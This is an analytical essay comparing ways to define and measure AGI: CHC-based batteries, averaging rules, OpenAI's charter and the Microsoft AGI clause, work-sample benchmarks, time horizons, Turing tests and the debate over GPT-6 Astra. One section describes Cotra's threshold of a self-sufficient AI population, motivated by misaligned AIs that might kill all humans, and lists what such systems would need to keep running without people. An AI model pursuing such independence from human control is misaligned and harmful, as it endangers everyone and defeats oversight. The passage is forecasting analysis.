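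| Model | One try | At least one success in 16 | All 16 correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

All five models look nearly perfect by the most lenient standard, but by the strictest, the best is five times as good as the worst. On average across the 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time.

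These results don't show that people are more reliable. Each person answered a question only once, and people were right 90.8% of the time on the final exam questions, below the single-try accuracy of the four best models in the table. If people made independent errors at that rate, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Their errors may not be independent, since someone who can count mugs can probably do it every time, but a single attempt per person can't confirm this. The exam also favors people because it includes only questions that some model had failed and most people had passed.

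GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore rank above people on this exam under a criterion based on average performance, but it might not under Legg's search for weak points, because it failed about 2% of the questions, or roughly eleven, nearly every time. If most people can answer those eleven and each question counts as a task, they are the weak points that Legg's teams would look for. If the task is counting objects in pictures generally, a few repeated failures matter much less.

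### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll battery

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed list of abilities with published scores. It defines AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. It specifies these abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which most modern intelligence tests follow. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another, both tests probably draw on the same ability. The theory groups dozens of narrow abilities into broad ones, with general intelligence at the top.

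Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the theory and gave each a weight of 10%. A total of 100% means AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Give the net force on an object moving at constant velocity | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
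| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Name someone met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape can't fold into a cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
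| Speed | Multiply 9 × 10 × 11 quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-4 scored zero in four domains, partly because it could not process images or sound. GPT-5 scored zero in only one, memory storage, because it kept nothing from one day to the next. It also scored zero on some parts of other domains, including avoiding hallucinations and the card-sorting task. Examiners can test for hallucinations by asking about Napoleon's strategy in South Africa, where he never campaigned. In the card-sorting task, the examiner says only whether each card is in the right place.

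In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website, so the 57% score is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. For example, the score of zero for card sorting is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's success at working out the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games.

The battery is a list of well-defined tasks, not a fixed set of questions, and anyone can assess a system by hand with the best tests available. This prevents developers from training on the answers, but two careful examiners could give the same system different scores. The human standard is also uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want abilities that well-educated people frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all of them. Yet their sample questions include the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Many educated adults know one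 of these, but far fewer know both. Burnell and colleagues cite this work among existing efforts to measure progress toward AGI, which they say lack robust comparisons with human performance.

### Turning ten scores into one

Hendrycks and colleagues average the ten domain scores, so a system with 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth still gets 90%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives the same system 0%.

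Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, because a machine is often only as good as its weakest part. Both averages belong to a family,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. Lower values of $p$ punish weaknesses more, until only the worst score matters. Fourati averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

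As evidence for this measure, Fourati notes that versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is much closer to 24% than to 58%, GPT-5's total in the data Fourati used. This is weak support because the share of puzzles a model solves and an average over ten abilities are on different scales, so there is no reason for them to agree.

The stricter averages are also very sensitive to scores near zero. With the scores in the table, GPT-5's geometric mean is 0, but it would be 39% if the model's memory storage score rose from 0% to 1% of the human standard. Fourati reports 16% because the calculation replaces zero with a tiny positive number. A number a thousand times smaller would have given 8%.

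Scores also depend on how a battery divides abilities into domains. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that CHC theory has a single broad ability for long-term storage and retrieval, which the battery splits in two. Merging the two and averaging their scores gives GPT-5 20% for memory and raises its geometric mean across the resulting nine domains from 0 to 54%. Its arithmetic mean rises only from 57% to 61%.

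The choice of averaging rule does not affect the criterion that Hendrycks and colleagues set, which is an average of 100%. No domain score can exceed 100%, so under any rule a system averages 100% only if it scores 100% in every domain. The choice does matter if someone lowers the threshold to, say, 90%, or interprets 57% as more than halfway to AGI.

One could also set a minimum for each ability instead of averaging. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores a system by its worst result in each family of tests and requires it to pass a threshold in every family. This rules out serious weaknesses directly, but adding tests to a family can lower the worst result and never raise it, so families with many tests become harder to pass.

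A strict rule of either kind could also exclude some people. A blind mathematician would score at or near zero in visual processing. This would lower her overall score by up to ten points under an ordinary average, but could reduce it to zero under a geometric mean. Anyone who defends a strict rule has to explain why lacking one sense rules out general intelligence in a machine but not in a person.

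Giving every ability equal weight is a separate problem. Reynolds argues that speed and memory shouldn't count equally, because a slow system can still learn and reason, whereas one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. Reynolds's illustrative weights depend partly on how closely each ability tracks general intelligence in people. Reasoning gets 14%, for example, and speed 6%. But memory storage gets only 7%, less than it does under equal weights. With the new weights, GPT-5's total rises from 57% to 64%, even though its inability to retain anything was Reynolds's main example of the problem with equal weights. Reynolds presents the weights as a starting point, and wants labs to report equal-weight scores as well and show how much the results depend on the choice of weights.

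### Workarounds and lasting abilities

A system that can't store memories may compensate by searching a database or rereading a long conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and try to exclude them, since they can make a system look more capable than it is. Reynolds agrees and gives the example of a model that remembers a user's preferences only as long as they remain in its context.

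This line is hard to draw consistently. GPT-5 took the test in a mode where it could reason step by step in writing. That could also be called a workaround, because the model uses its skill at writing to make up for weak reasoning. Nobody would test a person's memory after disabling the hippocampus, the part of the brain that forms new memories. If a notes file does the same job in a machine, an examiner needs a good reason to remove it. The problem is worse for a system made of several programs, none of which could pass alone. Testing it with some parts switched off assumes that an AGI must be a single self-contained mind, like a person's.

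This objection is strongest if a full score is *necessary* for AGI. A system that scores 100% without any tools would have all the listed abilities and could reasonably be called an AGI. A system that needs its notes to reach 100% might be one as well. Burnell and colleagues accept this and test whole systems, including their built-in tools. They admit that a model then seems to become more intelligent when it gets a better harness, and that a system with internet access can pass a history test without remembering any history. To partly address this, they give the human participants the same tools.

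Reynolds would instead test whether abilities last. If a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, the first score alone is misleading. Reynolds proposes measuring whether a system keeps what it has learned across sessions without outside help, whether it corrects its own errors over repeated attempts, and whether its pattern of strengths and weaknesses stays the same under new conditions. The last measure uses the correlation between two sets of scores, which doesn't detect a uniform decline. If scores of 80, 60 and 40 fall to 40, 30 and 20, the correlation is still perfect, so examiners also have to look at the scores themselves.

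Testing after a delay is a good addition, since most useful work takes more than one day. It allows a fair comparison, because an examiner could teach a person and a system the same procedure on Monday, let both keep notes, and see which can carry it out on Friday. This doesn't settle whether the notes file counts as outside help.

### Human categories and machine minds

CHC theory describes how people differ from one another, which may make it a poor guide to what machines lack. Factor analysis, the statistical method behind the theory, can find an ability only if some people have more of it than others, so the theory is most likely to miss abilities that all people share. For example, nearly every adult knows that a cup still exists after someone puts it in a cupboard. A test of this would show almost no differences between people and contribute nothing to the theory, even though a machine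 without that knowledge would be useless in a kitchen.

Abilities that occur together in people may also occur separately in machines. Kelly and colleagues compared how difficult 19 kinds of question were for people and for models, and found a correlation of −0.64 between the two. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the models' worst tasks, though people found them easy. The exact correlation means little, because the two groups answered partly different questions and the researchers had chosen questions that models fail. But the order of difficulty would be unlikely to be nearly reversed if machines had the same structure of abilities as people.

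Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they use the theory as a checklist. A list of human abilities is a reasonable way to look for gaps, whether or not those abilities go together in machines. Their list also includes knowledge that all adults share, such as what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete. These points defend the list well, but they don't justify inferring that a machine has a broad ability from a few tests, so evaluators have to test each narrow skill separately.

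Morris and colleagues had already warned that psychologists' tests may not measure the same thing in a computer as in a person, and that researchers need to check this first. Burnell and colleagues draw on a broader range of research, including brain imaging and studies of patients, which can reveal abilities that all healthy people share. They also expect machines to have abilities that don't fit their ten faculties, so a system could be superhuman in one of these without its profile showing it.

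### The reference cases

Thermostats and chess engines don't qualify as AGI under any of these approaches. Neither a thermostat nor Stockfish can do any of the tasks in the CHC battery, although DeepMind classes Stockfish as Superhuman among narrow systems.

The giant lookup table gets the same result as the system it copies because, by design, these definitions don't depend on how a system works. Private questions don't distinguish the two, since the table has an answer to every question, and neither does a delay. Legg's teams, with full access to the system, would soon discover that it was a table, but they wouldn't find a task that it failed and the original passed.

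A language model with fixed weights can score at most 90% on the CHC battery if it is not allowed to use notes. Its place in DeepMind's grid depends on whether learning is required. Morris and colleagues leave this question open, although they call learning essential to generality. Burnell and colleagues include learning and memory in their list of faculties and say that a robust system should retain new skills over time. But they test whole systems, so a model could meet that requirement with the help of its harness.

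Adults are most likely to fall short of thresholds that describe an ideal person. Few would be Competent across DeepMind's grid or score 100% on the CHC battery. Legg's minimal AGI comes closest to including ordinary people, but it is stricter than it looks. If 90% of people can do each of 1,000 tasks, the average person fails 100 of them, so a machine that could do all 1,000 would be more versatile than nearly everyone.

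## Real work, named tasks and human judges

The definitions in the previous section rely on tests of ability to infer what a system can do. Performance-based definitions use results instead, such as doing paid work, completing a named task or being indistinguishable from a person to a judge. The best known is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

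### The terms of OpenAI's definition

The charter doesn't limit "work" to cognitive work, so nursing and plumbing count. People often restate the definition more leniently. Fortune (2025) gives it as performing most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human, which leaves out physical work and requires only matching humans, not outperforming them. Under either version, raising one's own children doesn't count, because nobody pays for it.

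"Most" depends on what one counts. Suppose an economy has 60 manual workers who earn $30,000 a year and 40 office workers who earn $90,000. A machine that outperforms all the office workers and none of the manual ones covers 40% of the workers but two thirds of the wages. If it then drives the price of office work down by 90%, that work falls to a sixth of total spending on work, and the machine would no longer meet the definition it met before it went on sale.

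Naming a year in advance would fix this, but the result would then depend on the year chosen. Most people in 1800 worked on farms, and tractors and harvesters outperform them at much of that work. The charter requires high autonomy, which rules out tractors, but it doesn't specify how much autonomy is enough. A program that drafts contracts better than a lawyer but needs a lawyer to check every draft might or might not qualify.

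The word "humans" is also unclear. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that definitions like this one could refer to the best person at a task, a random person or an average. For paid work, the sensible comparison is probably with whoever would otherwise get the job.

Because the definition refers to "systems" in the plural, a thousand narrow programs, each better than people at one occupation, could meet it by together outperforming humans at most work, even though none of them had any breadth. The definition is therefore a better test for a large economic change than for general intelligence.

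No individual person meets this criterion, since nobody outperforms other people at most jobs. A thermostat and a chess engine also fail. The giant lookup table passes if it copies a system that passes. A language model with fixed weights could pass if its harness kept notes good enough for it to do jobs that last months.

### A definition in a contract

A vague definition of AGI matters more when money depends on it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 in exchange for access to its technology. According to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, OpenAI insisted that exclusive rights would revert to it once it achieved AGI. OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI, and Fortune reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare this too early.

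An undisclosed 2023 agreement reportedly set a profit threshold for AGI. According to a December 2024 report by The Information, quoted in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this threshold as an addition to the charter's definition, so the systems would also have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

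Profit is poor evidence of general intelligence. Alphabet made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, while an AGI that its owners gave away would make nothing. The profit threshold makes more sense as a payout. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft set a target of similar size in planning documents from early 2023. Even as a financial trigger, the threshold left room for dispute because it referred to the *ability* to generate profits, not to profits already earned.

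In October 2025 the companies gave an independent expert panel the job of verifying any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but their announcement didn't give the panel's criteria (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 either way. Reuters puts OpenAI's payments at about 20% of revenue, so OpenAI still had a strong incentive to declare AGI and Microsoft to dispute it. The companies' joint statement in February 2026 left the contractual definition and the process unchanged.

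Two months later the companies replaced the trigger with calendar dates and a cap on payments. Under the agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The Decoder and Willison both conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

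Reuters compares the old clause to early catastrophe bonds, which pay out after disasters such as hurricanes. Vague terms led to years of litigation, so issuers moved toward triggers that anyone can observe, like the wind speed at a specific location. But a storm can wreck a city even if the wind speed there stays below the threshold, and every precise criterion for AGI carries the same risk of missing what it is meant to detect.

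### Samples of paid work

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, prefers a measure on a much larger scale, growth of 10% a year in the world economy. Such growth would be hard to dismiss, but it might come long after the machines that caused it. Businesses took decades to reorganize around electricity and computers. To get results sooner, some researchers give AI systems samples of real work and compare what they produce with the work of professionals.

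OpenAI's GDPval is the broadest such sample. In *GDPVAL*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector they chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and requires a product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. An expert needs seven hours on average to complete one.

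For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's product with the human one without being told which was which. A single comparison took over an hour. The best of the seven models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. *GDPVAL*, a blog post about the benchmark (Arora, 2025), reports 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

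Parity on this scale isn't 50%, because ties count in the model's favor. If a share $t$ of comparisons are ties, a second expert exactly as good as the first would win half of the rest and score

$$t + \frac{1-t}{2} = \frac{1+t}{2}.$$

If 20% of comparisons are ties, parity is a score of 60%. GPT-5.2's score is above parity unless more than about 42% of its comparisons were ties. However, the charter requires systems to outperform people, and a system that tied every comparison would score 100% without doing so.

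More recent results mostly compare models with one another. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, models attempt the GDPval tasks with web access and the ability to run commands. Each model gets an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, and the model that anchors the scale has 1600. By the usual formula, a lead of $d$ points implies a win rate of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, so Opus 5.5 should win about 82% of comparisons with the anchor. The ratings don't show how often it would beat a human professional, because the scale includes no human work.

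Scores are lower on some other samples of work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks taken from professional workflows in 55 sub-industries, with outcomes that examiners can verify. The top-scoring model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of them and averages 77.4% with partial credit. Whether partial credit is meaningful depends on the job, since three quarters of a literature review can save someone a week, but a tax return that is three quarters correct may be worse than none.

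The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations and video games. The original freelancers took about 29 hours on average and charged about $630. Human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. That figure is too old to describe the models of late 2026, but it is still informative to compare it with GDPval, a serious attempt to sample paid work from the same autumn, on which the best AI scored almost 50%. The Remote Labor Index projects were longer than GDPval's tasks and relied more on formats that AI handled badly, such as video and 3D models. People therefore need to agree on how to sample work before a sample can show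 whether AI can do "most economically valuable work".

### Task time horizons

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, uses the length of tasks as its scale. It measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same ones. Models nearly always succeed at tasks that take a person a minute and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

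$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time $t$, and $k$ determines how quickly success falls. The number $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon is measured in the time a person would take, not how long the model can keep working, so a model might finish an eight-hour task in ten minutes.

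Suppose $h$ is 8 hours and $k$ is 1. The success rate on a two-hour task is then $1/(1+0.25) = 80\%$, so the 80% horizon is two hours. If the curve held for tasks that short, the 99% horizon would be about five minutes. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes.

Which of these matters depends on how much harm a mistake does and how easily someone can spot it. If automatic tests show whether a program works, a 50% success rate is very useful, since three independent attempts will produce at least one working program 87.5% of the time. If the task is to wire money to a supplier, even an 80% success rate is far too low.

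The scale has an advantage over percentages because an hour of human work means the same thing from one year to the next. It also allows a threshold that ordinary people understand, such as a month of work. But the measurement gets harder as models improve. In February 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was so wide because METR had too few tasks that the model failed. Adding longer tasks is expensive, since people must be paid to do them first. A long horizon on software tasks also doesn't establish a long horizon in other kinds of work. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the think tank RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend tracking time horizons as one imperfect indicator among several.

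### From sampled tasks to whole jobs

A machine that did well on every sampled task from an occupation might still be unable to do the job. The tasks researchers can put into a benchmark are mostly self-contained. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people, which take up most of the week for many office workers. They also stated each task precisely. In a real job, somebody has to notice that the task needs doing and find out what the client wants. The models did worse when the researchers gave them less context.

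Errors also accumulate over a long project. A system that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time will get all 20 right only 36% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and nobody corrects them. Good workers notice most of their mistakes, an ability that jobs depend on heavily and one-shot tasks barely test. Early in 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, said that models could surpass experts on one-shot tasks yet do worse on long, open-ended projects. Her example was Claude Opus 4.5, which couldn't run a profitable vending machine. She blamed weaknesses in learning on the job and in long-term memory.

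The inference can also fail in the other direction. A company can rearrange a job so that a machine does the parts it is good at and a person does the rest. A machine that makes more mistakes than a person may still be worth using if it is a hundred times cheaper. Such work would count as valuable, but hardly as highly autonomous.

An alternative is to test whole jobs. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Separate machines built for each job could pass this test, so Nilsson urged researchers to build general systems that could learn any of the jobs, as people do. Such a system would start out unqualified for nearly all of them. Requiring it to be able to learn any job is more reasonable than requiring expertise in every job, although few people could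 learn to be both a surgeon and an opera singer.

Fletcher and Khan describe the "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes the test for a job if it does the job and the employer decides to hire it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann sets the threshold at half of all jobs, weighted by money, and calls the result "transformative AI" rather than AGI. The employer sees the work as a whole, including parts that nobody would think to put in a benchmark. But the employer may be a poor judge, and a system without a convincing human body cannot pass for jobs that require showing up in person. In the example economy above, a system could reach the threshold with office work alone.

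### The imitation game

Alan Turing's original test, from 1950, also relies on a human judge. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. People have often treated this forecast as the test's pass mark.

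Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the three-party version of the Turing test with language models and published the results in 2025. After five-minute conversations, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a young, internet-savvy person. Without that persona, they picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that mostly turns users' statements into questions, 23% of the time.

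GPT-4.5 passed Turing's threshold of at most 70% correct identifications even without a persona, since interrogators were right only 64% of the time. They were right about ELIZA 77% of the time, and a threshold that a sixty-year-old script misses by only seven points is too lenient. Jones and Bergen's result with the persona is much stronger, because interrogators chose the machine as the human more often than they chose the actual person. However, they chose the person only 27% of the time, so a criterion that required a player to convince most interrogators would have excluded the people in those games.

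The persona made such a large difference because the game rewards impersonation. In Turing's own sample dialogue, the machine pauses for about 30 seconds over an addition and then gives the wrong answer. A machine that won't pretend to be human fails, however intelligent it is. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used the giant lookup table, which passes, to argue that passing doesn't show intelligence.

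Longer conversations with expert interrogators would be a much better test than five minutes with a member of the public, which mostly tests whether the machine sounds human. An interrogator with two hours could find out whether the other participant can learn an unfamiliar game, which is what ARC-AGI-3 tests.

### Coffee, screenplays and general relativity

A named task can be scored without judging whether a system seems human. The test of making coffee in an unfamiliar house, usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires several abilities that chess doesn't, and most adults can pass it. But it excludes every system without a body, including one that proves famous theorems, and it would exclude a person who can't use her arms. A robot that had practiced in ten thousand kitchens might also pass but be unable to water a plant. The task was informative when nobody was training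 for it, but once it was named, developers could train for it.

At the end of 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on whether AI could do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Many people can do some of these, such as following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh, or learning the basics of a new video game within hours. Others are professional tasks, such as writing a persuasive legal brief without inventing any cases, or producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. Three require work of the caliber that wins a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize.

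A machine needs to complete only eight of the ten tasks, so it can fail two of the three prize-level ones but must manage at least one. Hardly any human could do eight, which makes the list too strict as a criterion for human-level intelligence, though that isn't a fault in a bet about how far AI will get. Some tasks are also easier to judge than others. A computer can check the formal proof that one task requires, but the novels and screenplays need judges with taste, who will disagree.

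Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a single, harder task, in which developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This addresses the worry that language models only recombine what they have read, since no text from before 1911 contains the theory. The task also has an unusually clear answer, because the right equations account for a drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds per century, which astronomers had known about for decades but could not explain.

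Running the test properly would be difficult. A scanned book from 1905 may have a modern preface, and a few such leaks could spoil the result. There is also far less text from before 1911 than from the internet age, so a system might fail only because it had too little to learn from. And the examiners know the answer, so any hint or choice of question could steer the system toward it. The test's difficulty also depends on the cutoff date. By 1911 Einstein had already published the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and had calculated that gravity bends light. A 1904 cutoff would make the test much harder, because the system would first have to discover special relativity.

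Passing the test would be very strong evidence of scientific creativity, but we would learn little about general intelligence from a failure, since nearly all people would fail too. The test also doesn't measure whether the system could plan a dinner or comfort a friend. It suits what Shane Legg calls full AGI better than what he calls minimal AGI.

### Rules for settling forecasts

Forecasting platforms need criteria that an administrator can apply without an argument. Metaculus, where people predict future events, has a question about "weakly general" AI that requires a single system to meet four conditions:

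- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an old chatbot competition;
- answer at least 90% of a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns correctly;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT college-entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

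A stricter question instead requires a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and sound, a set of programming problems, exam questions in dozens of subjects, and the assembly of a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari. The system has to average at least 90% on the exam questions and get at least 75% in every subject.

These rules are public, and nobody can change them when a result is inconvenient. But they also go out of date for reasons unrelated to intelligence. The Loebner Prize stopped running after 2019. Developers train language models on so much of the internet that keeping the number of SAT exams in the training data below ten, as the third condition requires, would take deliberate effort, and nobody has a commercial reason to make it. A model that could do everything a mathematician can might therefore technically fail that condition. The rules are hard for people too. Few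 adults could average 90% on exams that range from law to virology, though many could assemble the model Ferrari.

Survey questions are less detailed, and small differences in wording can have large effects. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. They explain the 69-year gap by saying that the second milestone also requires economic deployment. But the survey told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it. If respondents followed that instruction, most of the gap must come from asking about occupations instead of tasks, even though an occupation consists of tasks. It is probably easier to imagine a machine doing any given task than one that could do every job. An AGI forecast quoted without the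 exact question therefore leaves out much of what determines the answer.

### An AI population that could survive without people

Cotra avoids the term AGI where possible and proposes a self-sufficient AI population as a threshold based on its consequences. This is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra chose this threshold because misaligned AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would soon shut down as well.

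The requirements go far beyond doing well on tests. To avoid powering down, the AIs would have to repair the grid and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, run lithography machines and find substitutes when materials ran out. Later they would need new science to deal with problems such as pollution from their own industry or a geomagnetic storm.

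Requiring self-sufficiency excludes some systems that most people would call AGI. A machine could match every human scientist and engineer and still fail because people operate the power plants by hand. For this reason, Morris and colleagues at DeepMind wanted a definition that didn't depend on deployment. Cotra considers dependence on deployment an advantage, since AI companies and chipmakers would automate their own production as soon as they could. Someone who expects regulation or slow construction to delay them for decades disagrees with Cotra about the future, and Cotra wants forecasts to bring out such disagreements. In early 2026, Cotra thought that a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

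Self-sufficiency also differs from intelligence. Bacteria have reproduced without people for billions of years, and no individual person could maintain a modern economy alone. The threshold works for AI because today's hardware takes enormous skill to make and maintain. If computers could grow like algae, a much less capable population of AIs might meet it.

Nobody can run the full test, which would require removing all the people. An experimenter could run a small part of it, for example by locking the doors of an automated chip factory for a year and seeing what broke. Cotra expects a period in which AIs do most of the research and robots do much of the physical work, while a few people still help with some tasks. It would be hard to tell then whether those people were irreplaceable.

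## One system under different criteria: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and within three days two prominent executives had said that AGI was here. Astra's many published results make it a good case for seeing where the criteria agree, where they conflict, and where nobody has collected the evidence.

### The claims and the replies

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the claim in several ways. At the launch briefing, he said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He left the decision to readers but said "I think we're there" (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

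Brockman was less specific before the launch. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This claim doesn't need a definition of AGI. If everyone has their own threshold and models keep improving, a model will eventually pass more than half of the thresholds. A survey could check whether that has happened, but it would measure people's opinions of Astra rather than its intelligence.

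Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" on X on September 6. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data center campus in Texas. Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra and invested $30 billion in the company in February. Huang gave no definition of AGI this time, but when he made a similar claim in March, he relied on a stated definition involving a company worth $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

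Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* also quotes him as calling the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he also raised Huang's financial incentive, which is a good reason to ask for evidence but doesn't make the claim false. In comments on Astra reproduced in the forum post *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus expected the model to do best in areas where answers are easy to verify. As far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.

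Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, also replied in Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. He said he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Shane Legg and François Chollet recommend the same kind of search for weak points. Some evidence already supports Walsh. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, repeatedly failed about 2% of the simple questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, although the people who took that exam were not eight-year-olds.

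Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the magazine that no definition is stable enough to support a verdict on Astra. This is a strong objection to announcing AGI without a definition, but a weaker one if the claim names a criterion first, because people can then at least check whether Astra meets it. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and also said it was "sort of" here.

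### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, the organization behind the field's annual conference, responded on September 10 with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which found that neither executive had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web disagrees about Brockman, saying that he used OpenAI's phrase "systems generally smarter than humans". It attributes this phrase to OpenAI's charter, but the charter uses a different definition. Even if Brockman meant this phrase, it doesn't specify which humans or which tasks, so it provides neither a test nor a threshold.

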